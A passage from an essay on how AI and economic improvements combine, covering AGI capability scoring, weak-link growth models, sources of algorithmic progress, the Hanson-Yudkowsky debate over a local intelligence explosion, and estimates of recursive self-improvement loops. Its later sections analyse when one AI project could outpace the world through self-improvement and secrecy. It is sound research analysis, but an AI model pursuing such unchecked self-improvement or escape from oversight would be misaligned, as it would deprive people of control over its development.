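With *s* = 0.1 and *k* = 10, this is 1 / 0.91, or 1.10, as in the table. Even if the step took no time, the program would run only 1.11 times as fast.

Amdahl's law assumes that a program's workload stays the same. John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with faster computers usually take on bigger problems. A weather forecaster might use a faster machine to divide the map into smaller squares, and the part that was sped up would then make up a larger share of the work.

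Under any power mean, a better part never makes the whole worse, so power means can't describe the eleven-speed cassette on the old bicycle. They also assume that improving one part leaves the quality of the others unchanged, which is often false when developers train a model.

### GPT-5's uneven abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems by adding up ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent. They chose equal weights to reward breadth.

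| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (%)** | **27** | **57** |

Adding the scores is the same as setting *p* to 1. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* objects that this lets an AI look fairly general while completely lacking an essential ability. It recalculates the totals for values of *p* from 1 down to −1 and proposes the average over that range as a better measure. Its total for GPT-5 at *p* = 1 is 58, one point more than in the table above.

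| Value of *p* | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 58 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 16 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

Most of the fall in GPT-5's score comes from its zero for storing long-term memories. Any zero makes a geometric mean zero, so the paper replaces zeros with one in a million. Without this replacement, GPT-5 would score 0 instead of 16 when *p* is 0. With one in a billion, it would score about 8.

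The paper also describes a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent for storing memories and is otherwise identical. With Hendrycks and colleagues' scores, this change would raise the ordinary average only from 57 to 60, but it would raise the geometric mean from 0 to about 54 and the harmonic mean from 0 to about 49. If the stricter rules are right, almost any improvement in that one ability is worth more than perfecting several others.

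However, these results depend heavily on how the list divides intelligence, and they can change even when the model doesn't. If we average the three memory scores into one, as in Burnell and colleagues' scheme, and give the resulting eight abilities equal weight, GPT-5's ordinary average rises from 57 to 65, its geometric mean from 0 to 58, and its harmonic mean from 0 to 51.

The paper defends its measure by comparing it with other tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to the measure's 24 per cent for GPT-5 than to 58. GPT-4 scored about 6 per cent on a different reasoning test, close to the measure's 7. This is weak evidence, because it covers only two models and the percentages are not on a common scale. A harder set of puzzles would have lowered GPT-5's scores without making its abilities any less balanced.

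Human ability categories may also be a poor guide to which abilities an AI can do without. The paper argues that in people, extreme imbalance between abilities usually means impairment. But the two men with severe aphasia scored well above average on pattern puzzles. Henry Molaison, who lost almost all ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, still had an above-average IQ, though he couldn't live independently. His memory loss mattered much more for running a household than for taking an IQ test, so there is probably no single correct value of *p* for intelligence as a whole.

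An AI system can also work around a missing ability in ways that a person can't. For example, a scaffold can save notes to a file and put them back into the model's input the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues test for the underlying abilities instead of accepting such workarounds. That makes sense for a definition of human-like intelligence, but it makes their score less useful for predicting how much work a system can do. They don't offer the score as a forecast of automation. Their two profiles are also out of date, because much stronger models have appeared since GPT-5.

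### Weak links in the economy

Economists use the same kind of formula to study what happens when machines get better at some tasks and not others. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy's output as a power mean of many tasks. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Instead of *p*, economists usually give the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The two are related by:

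*p* = (*σ* − 1) / *σ*

An elasticity of 0.5 gives *p* = −1, the rule behind Amdahl's law. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which gives *p* = −2.3 and makes weak links matter even more. They base this partly on studies of how easily firms have replaced workers with machines. They also note that computers' share of income in American business fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power grew enormously. We would expect this if cheap computing can't make up for a shortage of everything else.

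Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(*σ* / (1 − *σ*))

| Tasks that become infinitely productive | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work (a third of costs) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
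| 95% of costs | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use the first two rows as examples, and assume that cognitive work earns half of all pay. With their elasticity of 0.3, infinitely productive software would make the economy less than 1 per cent richer. The table also shows that the gain depends heavily on the elasticity, especially when machines can do nearly everything. The estimates behind 0.3 come from past machines, and nobody can yet measure the elasticity for an economy in which AI does most of the work.

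Jones and Tonetti also estimate how weak links affected past growth. They conclude that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but automated no more tasks, they would have lost at least 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the growth came from machines taking over more tasks, because improving a fixed set of tasks brings smaller and smaller benefits.

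These figures rely on estimates from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one by each decade. If the true rate of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the smallest gap consistent with the business data falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They then simulate the future, with machines doing a growing share of both production and research. More automation leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than it would be with constant growth. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent a year by 2030, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Real incomes can't become infinite, so this result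 means that growth becomes too fast for the model to describe.

Jones and Tonetti call their results preliminary. In slides for a January 2026 talk, *Past Automation and Future AI*, they used an elasticity of 0.5 and projected that income in 2060 would be 19 per cent higher than under constant growth. The forecast therefore changed much less than the one-off gains in the table suggest, probably because each version has to match the same historical growth.

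Weak links also make it easier to do damage than to do good. In the example with ten equal parts and a harmonic mean, making one part ten times better improves the whole by 10 per cent, but making one part ten times worse cuts the whole almost in half. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may therefore delay the benefits of AI while bringing its risks forward. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to the economy but still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

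### Can a general AI strengthen the weakest link?

Some AI researchers and executives expect much faster growth than this. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to economists' belief that weak links are a serious constraint.

The main reply is that the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model are weak because people do them and people improve slowly. If AI and robots could do every task, no task would be limited by how slowly people improve. This is consistent with the model, in which growth explodes once machines can do everything. So the disagreement is mostly about how soon machines will take over the last tasks.

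Jones and Tonetti estimate the rate of automation from decades in which most machines did one kind of work, so people had to invent a new machine for each task. A general AI might learn many tasks without a separate invention for each one, and automation would then be much faster than the historical rate. But some of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, require physical work as well as intelligence, and capable robots may take longer to arrive than capable software.

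Being able to work on any part is a large advantage when weak links matter. In the earlier example, making one part ten times better made the whole only 1.10 times better under the harmonic mean. Suppose an AI could instead spread that improvement evenly, making each of the ten parts 1.26 times better (1.26¹⁰ is about 10). The whole would then be 1.26 times better under every rule in the table. If some parts started out worse, the AI could gain even more by improving the worst one first.

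This only works if the AI can improve every part. Jones points out that computers can invert a matrix (a table of numbers) almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. An AI might well learn to make that decision, but a drug trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years, however clever the people or machines that analyse it.

A second reply is that AI could change the list of tasks. Email made much of postal workers' work unnecessary without making them faster. Jones and Tonetti keep the list fixed and treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. For example, farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite.

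Removing a task may help less than it seems to. When *p* is negative, a task that becomes infinitely productive drops out of the sum, just as it would if nobody had to do it any more. The table of infinite gains therefore also applies to removing tasks, and if *σ* is 0.5, removing a task that makes up 2 per cent of costs adds at most 2 per cent to output. To gain more, an AI would have to remove much larger tasks or invent products that people value in new ways. Jones and Tonetti report that a version of their model with new products gave many of the same predictions, but they leave a full treatment to later research.

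### Where better AI training methods came from

Researchers have measured how improvements combine in the methods for training language models, a case that matters directly for self-improving AI. A better method lets a model reach the same performance with less computation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Such a gain could come from many small improvements, as Robin Hanson would expect, or from a few large ones.

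In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, replaced one modern component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to predict text equally well. The components included the optimiser, which decides how training adjusts the weights, and the method of representing each word's position in a sentence. Most of the modern versions improved efficiency by a factor of less than 2.

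The gains also overlapped. If two methods each halve the computation and neither affects the other, using both should cut it to a quarter. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied all the separate gains together and got a 21.7-fold gain, but using everything at once gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Some of the methods probably fix the same problem.

Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the difference between a factor of 7.9 and one of 22,000 could come from improvements that are worth more in larger models. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these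 trends to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023, and estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers had improved efficiency by a factor of 352.

The other improvement of this kind was a better way to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting this produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Everything else they counted, apart from the two large improvements, produced a 2.6-fold gain. Multiplying the gains from all of these gives a total of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two large improvements account for 88 per cent of the total.

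Progress may have come mostly from two large steps, but the evidence is indirect. Gundlach and colleagues assumed an amount of computation for 2023 that is tens of thousands of times more than any run in the study used. When they made the difference between the LSTM and transformer trends 25 per cent smaller or larger, their estimate of total progress ranged from 485 to 35,860, but the two large steps still accounted for most of it.

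*Algorithmic progress in language models* had compared published models statistically and found the opposite, that methods whose benefits grow with scale had contributed very little. However, developers used more computation almost every year, so it is hard to tell from published models whether a gain came from newer methods or larger runs. The experiments separate these two explanations better, but only for small models.

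Neither study settles what drives progress now. Gundlach and colleagues did not test different training data, and they stopped at methods from 2023, before reinforcement learning produced models that reason at length. They cite a September 2026 essay whose title claims that progress in this kind of training is "mostly coming from data".

If Gundlach and colleagues are right about the transformer, it helped developers with large computing budgets far more than those with small ones, so better methods and more computation are complementary. This also makes good methods harder to find. A method that looks mediocre in a small experiment may matter most at full size, and one that makes small models worse could still make large ones better. An AI system that searched for improvements by testing them on small models might discard the best ones.

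## Would a mind made of many modules rule out rapid self-improvement?

If AI improves mainly through many small advances, one AI is unlikely to pull far ahead of all the others. Robin Hanson has argued this since 2008 against Yudkowsky, who thought that a single AI might improve itself from unremarkable to far beyond human ability within weeks or even hours, a process they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects most of their debate, which began on a blog. It also includes their in-person debate in 2011 about whether the first to reach such an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs.

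### Hanson's argument from many modules

Hanson gave his argument in its clearest form in 2014, in response to *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over a great many of them.
2. Doing well across so many tasks takes thousands of good modules. Innovation is also a broad task, so a much better innovator needs much better versions of thousands of modules.
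3. There is therefore no one place to improve intelligence.
4. The rest of the world is improving modules too, and its teams sell and copy the results. A project that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources therefore can't become intelligent much faster than the world as a whole.

The conclusion applies only to a local explosion, in which one project outruns everyone else. Hanson expects machines to eventually become better than people at nearly every mental task, and he accepts that the whole economy might then grow much faster. He compares people who imagine one project inventing superintelligence to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and imagines a blacksmith forging one, when industry actually required thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

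Hanson's main evidence comes from the history of innovation. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he pointed out that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and that the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. Large insights also usually need many small ones to become useful.

Hanson's most specific example is Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks a few more key insights would hardly have helped, because the tools also needed thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders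 and users. Yudkowsky thought the feedback loop was too weak because better tools didn't improve the researchers' brains.

The weakest part of Hanson's argument is the move from step 2 to step 3. A system can have thousands of modules that all rely on the same thing. For example, a hospital has many specialised departments, but a faster blood test helps most of them. In a trained AI system, the modules could all rely on the training method, because it builds them. Hanson doubts that learning works like this. He thinks a project could become much better at learning only by getting better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

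### How Yudkowsky thought improvements could spread

Yudkowsky also believed that intelligence has many parts. In his 2002 paper on the five levels, he blamed AI's early failures partly on a search for one simple principle behind intelligence. He compared the mind's subsystems to the heart, since removing the heart does more than make a person slightly less efficient. So he and Hanson agreed that the mind has parts but disagreed about whether improving some of them improves all the others. Yudkowsky thought that a gain in learning or self-improvement tends to raise other abilities.

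The last part of his paper explains how this could happen by distinguishing whatever makes the improvements from the stock of things it improves. In weak self-improvement, the stock grows and its contents reinforce one another, but the improver stays the same. His example is human culture, in which knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge while human brains stay roughly constant. In strong self-improvement, the gains also make the improver more intelligent. An AI that can rewrite its own code could improve this way.

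Strong self-improvement begins when the AI reworks one of its own components, a step Yudkowsky called self-encapsulation. Suppose an AI rewrites the program that searches its memory. If its programmers later make it better at planning, it can use that skill to rewrite the memory search again, so the system gains two improvements from the programmers' one.

At first, this second gain would be small. Suppose a system has 100 equally important components, and better planning lets the AI make a further 5 per cent improvement to each one it has already reworked. The average quality of the components rises by 0.1 per cent if it has reworked two of them, and by 4 per cent if it has reworked 80. Yudkowsky therefore expected human programmers to do most of the work for a long time. A weak AI would start by improving small parts of itself, and only those for which the programmers had supplied a clear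 measure of success. He warned that nobody could count on exponential growth from an unintelligent starting point.

Yudkowsky also distinguished self-improvement from optimisation. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, can make a program run faster, but only until it has applied its fixed set of routines. An AI would get further only if each round of improvements made it clever enough to find new ones. Yudkowsky compared this to a row of dominoes, where whether they all fall depends on how they are spaced. He admitted that nobody knew how intelligent an AI would have to be before the process could continue without people.

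Hanson replied that economies are full of similar loops. Cheaper transport lets people trade over longer distances, which allows more specialised firms, including firms that make better transport. Few such loops produce explosive growth. Yudkowsky thought the comparison missed what was new, because the human brains doing the inventing had stayed the same in all of these cases. Both points are fair, and whether such a loop produces explosive growth depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next.

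### Evidence they read in opposite ways

In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson lists six reasons Yudkowsky gave for thinking that powerful insights into the design of minds remain undiscovered. One is that human abilities have a strong common factor, g. Hanson answered that g could arise without any special design feature in cleverer people. Overlapping modules could produce it, as in Thomson's model, and so could clever people's tendency to have children with one another. Since g fits either view, it does little to settle the dispute. Relying on it also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's own paper, which says that AI should be concerned with what all human minds have in common, not with what makes one person slightly cleverer than another.

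Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees is stronger. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and seems to have much the same layout, but no number of chimpanzees could do a scientist's job. He concluded that a fairly small change in a mind's design can make an enormous difference to what it can do.

Hanson thinks the important difference was culture, and that no big change in brain design was necessary. Humans had language, free hands and wide ranges, so they could pass on what they learned and had more use for it. He suggests that culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of the traits that support it. On his account, the early human population began to grow faster, but the size it could sustain didn't suddenly jump.

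This explanation is partly consistent with Yudkowsky's point, because it allows modest changes to individual minds to have huge effects once they pass a threshold. But those effects came from many minds sharing knowledge over a very long time. Hanson also noted that chimpanzees could not copy what humans had gained, whereas later societies could copy farming and industry. The comparison therefore supports a local explosion only if rival AI projects would be as unable to copy the leader as chimpanzees were to copy humans.

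Hanson and Yudkowsky also drew opposite lessons from the work of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Lenat's program Eurisko, from around 1980, could revise its own rules of thumb, and Yudkowsky admired its design. Lenat concluded that AI systems learned slowly because they knew too little. He started Cyc, a project in which people typed in a vast number of common-sense facts. Hanson took this as evidence that a mind's content matters more than its architecture. Yudkowsky thought Cyc's facts were labels with almost no understanding behind them. By 2011, Hanson accepted that Cyc still did not learn fast, and suggested it might have too little content or the wrong kind.

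One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that people make many systematic errors in reasoning, which he thought a better design could avoid. Hanson replied that brains have to give up some accuracy to save time and resources, and that the errors may do little harm in real choices. Yudkowsky also thought the invention of science showed that one general method could speed up many fields. Hanson said that science needed a large enough community but no change to anyone's brain. A further reason Yudkowsky gave was that researchers who aim at general AI concentrate on architecture. Hanson pointed out that they are a small minority of AI researchers.

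### Whether AIs would trade modules

Hanson's fourth step assumes that improvements spread between AI projects. If projects can easily use one another's modules, a leader's gains soon help its rivals, and the leader can make more progress by buying modules from others than by working alone.

When Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed this in 2008, Yudkowsky thought it would be very hard for AIs to trade knowledge and improvements. If two AIs each formed their own concept of an apple, they would store whatever they later learned about apples in different internal languages, even if they ran the same code. Different designs would make the problem worse. An AI could usually relearn everything from raw data more easily. For the same reason, an AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code, so its improvements, and the further improvements they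 led to, would tend to stay inside it.

Hanson replied that most new technologies start in many incompatible forms and then converge on a standard. Early steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail tubes, for example, look strange now because other designs won. He expected AI projects that shared standards to overtake loners who started from scratch.

Yudkowsky also doubted that the world would be full of specialised AIs, each brilliant at one job. Abilities such as biological research depend on many parts of the mind working together, so he thought an AI that could do such research could probably learn many other jobs too. He compared a mind that could do only one such job to an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

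### How their predictions turned out

In 2023 one reader went through the debate to see whose predictions had done better. The table gives the main points.

| Question | Hanson's view | Yudkowsky's view | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing between AI projects | Designs converge and sharing gets easier | Different designs make sharing very hard | Most leading systems use transformers, and new methods spread quickly |
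| Typing in facts by hand | Promising | Nearly worthless | Language models far surpassed Cyc |
| Computing power | A main source of progress | Less important than good algorithms | Progress took enormous amounts of it |
| Accumulated human knowledge | Essential | A good enough design could skip much of it | Essential for language models, but not for the best Go program |

The reader judged that Hanson had done slightly better overall. Yudkowsky was clearly right about Cyc. He was also right to expect AI before anyone could copy a human brain into a computer, while Hanson had thought brain copying slightly more likely to come first. But Yudkowsky had suggested that a 2008 desktop computer might be able to run a mind as intelligent as a human's, and someone who believed him would have been very surprised by how much computation AI needed.

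Other readers disputed the verdict on sharing because developers usually train new models from scratch and rarely reuse what an older model learned, and because merging works only between models with a shared starting point. The verdict should probably depend on what is being shared. Research methods spread much as Hanson expected, while learned internal representations are still difficult to move between unrelated models. But what one model has learned can also be passed to another through ordinary text. For example, Huan and colleagues trained one model on a larger model's solutions to mathematics problems, which did not require the two to represent numbers in the same way.

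The evidence on whether AI needs to learn from human knowledge is also mixed. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself to play Go better than any person without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to be capable of this. Language models are much broader than AlphaGo Zero, and they learned from much of what people have written.

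Hanson has a harder time explaining why one kind of network, trained mostly to predict text, can write programs, summarise contracts and answer questions about chemistry. He had expected breadth to come from many separately developed tools, and some readers thought his view implied that training a single network this way would hardly work. Yudkowsky later claimed that systems such as GPT-3 fitted his own side of the debate better than Hanson's. He had predicted that an AI with humanlike ability in one demanding field could also work in others, but the 2023 reader could find no clear statement in the debate that a simple design would achieve this.

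Hanson also seems to have underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2019, he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which looks much less likely now. He added that he could change his view of intelligence if he saw examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system. The transformer may be one, since Gundlach and colleagues traced much of the gain in training efficiency to it. But a large innovation doesn't cause a local explosion if everyone can copy it, and Google's rivals could use the transformer because Google published the design.

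Neither man's forecast of the explosion itself has been fully tested. Yudkowsky thought it possible, but less likely, that programmers would improve an AI smoothly, perhaps as far as average human ability, without the AI understanding itself well enough to take over the work. He said this would count against him to some degree. Language models have mostly developed this way so far. He thought it much less likely that an AI would then keep improving just as smoothly past the smartest humans, so that would be stronger evidence against him.

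Some of the scoring depends on how generously one reads the predictions, and the people who have compared them still disagree. One argued that a prediction is too vague to count if people can't agree on whether it came true.

### Improvement without a single self

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether one AI could outpace the rest of the world. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks rapid improvement does not require any single AI to improve itself. In a 2019 report, he described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translating, designing and programming, including one that develops new services. Together, these services could do anything a general AI could do, without a central agent that had to understand or rewrite itself.

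In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler argues that AI research already works this way. His first example is automatic differentiation. To train a neural network, researchers have to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. They used to work out the formulas by hand for each new type of network, which was slow and led to mistakes. Software such as Theano automated this work, so researchers could try many more designs and far more people could take part.

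Other tools help researchers choose settings before a training run, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. Trying every combination of ten values for three settings takes 1,000 full runs. Better search methods use the results so far to choose what to try next, and use short runs to rule out poor settings. Drexler reports that these methods often cut the computation needed by a factor of ten. Other programs search for good network designs, write efficient code for AI chips or summarise the scientific literature. Some of these tools are themselves AI systems, so they improve as AI research advances.

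The process is recursive even though no tool works on itself. Faster training allows more experiments, some experiments lead to better programming tools, and researchers use those tools to make training faster. People still connect many of the steps, but Drexler expects automation to take over more of this work too, because coordinating tools is just another task. He also expects the gains to be uneven, because removing one bottleneck brings only a modest gain while removing all of them would be revolutionary.

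Drexler's account avoids the weakest part of each side's argument because it doesn't require a single place to improve intelligence or one AI that understands its whole design. His examples make the mechanism convincing, but they don't measure how much faster research becomes overall or show who benefits. One company could own thousands of specialised tools and keep them all secret, so progress could be local to that company even though no individual AI was improving itself.

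### Do separate parts make self-improvement slower or faster?

Many separate modules slow improvement if each needs its own work and few people or machines can do it. Suppose a system has 1,000 modules, and redesigning each takes an engineer a month. Ten engineers would need 100 months, or more than eight years.

Separate modules could make improvement much faster once an AI can do the engineers' work. If a mind has 1,000 modules and one copy of the AI takes a month to redesign each, developers with enough computing power to run 1,000 copies could redesign every module in a month. But if each redesign has to wait for the one before, the job takes 1,000 months, or about 83 years, no matter how many copies they run.

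Separate modules can also be faster to test. A developer can check a new calculator in seconds, but has to train a model to find out whether a new training method works. Fast tests help only if they predict how the module will affect the whole system, and the test of Wu and colleagues' distance network did not predict that.

Interdependence can also slow improvement, because a change to one part may require changes to many others. Yudkowsky gives the example of the genetic code. DNA instructions consist of three-letter words, and the 64 possible words stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal, so many are duplicates. Giving a duplicate a new meaning would allow new kinds of protein, but it would also garble existing instructions throughout the organism unless millions of other changes happened at once. Natural selection has therefore left the code almost unchanged.

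An intelligent designer could plan all the changes together. So interdependence might hold an AI back until it could make coordinated changes, and then many improvements might become possible at once. Yudkowsky similarly mentions that a general AI might hardly work until all its parts are in place and then improve abruptly, as our ancestors did when they became human. A similar prediction follows from Goertzel's idea of cognitive synergy. If so, progress would look slow for a long time and give little warning of the jump.

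Connections between modules can also spread one gain through the whole system, especially if the improved module helps to build the others. A better training method, for example, might improve a model's programming, translation and planning together. But connections can spread damage in the same way, and training on mathematics alone made some models worse at other tasks.

So neither modularity nor interdependence settles the speed of improvement on its own. Each conclusion needs a further premise.

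| Structure of the system | Effect on self-improvement | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Many separate modules | Slower | Each needs its own work, and few people or AIs can do it |
| Many separate modules | Faster | Many copies of an AI can work at once, and cheap tests show what helps the whole |
| Strongly connected parts | Slower | Useful changes have to come together, and the AI can't plan them |
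| Strongly connected parts | Faster | A gain in one part improves the others more than it disrupts them |

Modularity is a better argument against a local explosion than against fast progress in general. A part that is easy to replace in one system is usually easier to sell, copy or steal for use in another. Separate parts could speed up the leading project while helping its rivals to keep up. A tightly connected system is harder to copy piece by piece, so more of its gains might stay inside it, as Yudkowsky expected. But a rival that got hold of the weights could still copy the whole system.

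Hanson's argument also depends on how much of the world's research the leading project does at the start. Suppose a project does a share *s* of all AI research, and its AI makes its own research *k* times faster while everyone else's stays the same. It then does more research than the rest of the world combined if:

*k* > (1 − *s*) / *s*

A project with 1 per cent of the world's research would need to become more than 99 times faster, and one with 20 per cent just over four times faster. If the project's rivals copied enough to double their own speed, these thresholds would double to 198 and eight. Hanson was arguing against a project that began with a tiny fraction of the world's resources. His argument is much weaker against one that already does a large share of the research and can keep its improvements secret.

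## What does AI's present role in its own development show?

When Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate in 2008, no AI system could do much AI research. Some now can, so researchers have begun to measure how much one improvement contributes to the next.

### The arithmetic of the loop

Suppose a developer makes an AI system slightly better, and the better system helps to produce a further gain *r* times as large. That gain leads to another, *r* times as large again, and so on. As a multiple of the first gain, the total is:

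1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + ... = 1 / (1 − *r*)

The total is about 1.4 times the first gain if *r* is 0.3, and 10 times if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1, every gain is as large as the one before, and the total has no limit.

The number *r* is itself a sum, because AI can help with many parts of AI development. Each part contributes the amount by which a better AI improves it, multiplied by the amount that this improvement adds to the next AI. Here is an example with invented values:

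| Part of development | Improvement in the part when the AI gets 1% better | Gain to the next AI from each 1% improvement in the part | Contribution to *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | 2% | 0.05% | 0.10 |
| Training data | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.15 |
| Choice of experiments | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| **Total** | | | **0.30** |

This AI is much better at improving code than data, but data contributes more to *r* because the next AI depends on it more.

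When AI helps with two parts of development, the combined effect on the total gain is larger than the sum of the separate effects. Suppose each part contributes 0.4 to *r*. With either part alone, the total is 1.67 times the first gain, so the loop adds 0.67 times that gain. With both, *r* is 0.8 and the total is 5 times the first gain, so the loop adds 4 times that gain. The two parts are therefore complementary even if neither directly affects the other.

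### How strong is the loop now?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong the loop would have to be for AI progress to keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips. They avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people apply it to any feedback and others only to fully automated research.

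Their model uses elasticities. The elasticity of one quantity with respect to another is the percentage by which the first changes when the second rises by 1 per cent. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI algorithms, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to reach the same performance. Let *Ȧ* be the rate at which *A* improves, and let *C* be the AI's capabilities. Progress in algorithms sustains its own acceleration if:

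ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1

The first term covers the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. It is well below 1 in most industries because discoveries get harder to make. The second term covers the loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and that AI then finds still better algorithms.

To estimate the loop, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange this condition into three numbers whose product must exceed 1. The product corresponds to *r*.

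- The first is the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research effort, meaning researchers and computing power, has also roughly tripled. They therefore set this number at 1.
- The second is the extra research effort that comes from a more capable AI. They have almost no direct evidence for it.
- The third is the extra capability that comes from better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, and estimate this number at about 6.5. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then adds about 0.065 points to the index.

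For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think the actual effect has been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a model from February 2025, when AI may not have sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive, a figure that is probably too high. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9 per cent per point (1.09¹⁶ is about 4). At that rate, *r* is about 0.59 and the total gain is about 2.4 times the first gain.

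The conclusion depends heavily on rough figures. Cunningham and colleagues list, but don't use, an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only triples, the return to research is 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold drops from 15 per cent to about 7, below their estimate of 9. But if AI has only doubled productivity since February 2025, the effect is about 4 per cent per point, below both thresholds.

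The loop also seems to be getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over two years may understate the present effect. In a METR note, two of the paper's authors call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calibration leaves out a slower feedback loop through revenue. Better AI brings in more money to pay for chips and data, which improve AI further. This loop could speed up progress even if AI contributed nothing to research.

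### Cases in which AI improved one component

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, uses Gemini language models to propose changes to a program, tests the results and builds on the best versions. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that AlphaEvolve made an important kernel, a small routine that does heavy calculation on a chip, 23 per cent faster in Gemini's training. Total training time fell by only 1 per cent, according to Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. A 23 per cent speed-up saves about 19 per cent of a kernel's running time, so this kernel must have taken up about 5 per cent of the training time, which is the most that speeding it up could save.

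AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and helped to train it, which makes a real but weak feedback loop. If the 1 per cent saving in training counts as a 1 per cent gain in efficiency, it is worth about 0.065 points on the capabilities index. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres, which recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power. The 1 per cent saving and the 0.7 per cent recovery are Google's own figures.

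The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues described in 2025, rewrites its own scaffold while the language model inside it stays the same. It keeps an archive of coding agents. At each step it selects one, has that agent modify its own code, and tests the new version on programming problems. Its score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The changes included better tools for editing files and better handling of long inputs.

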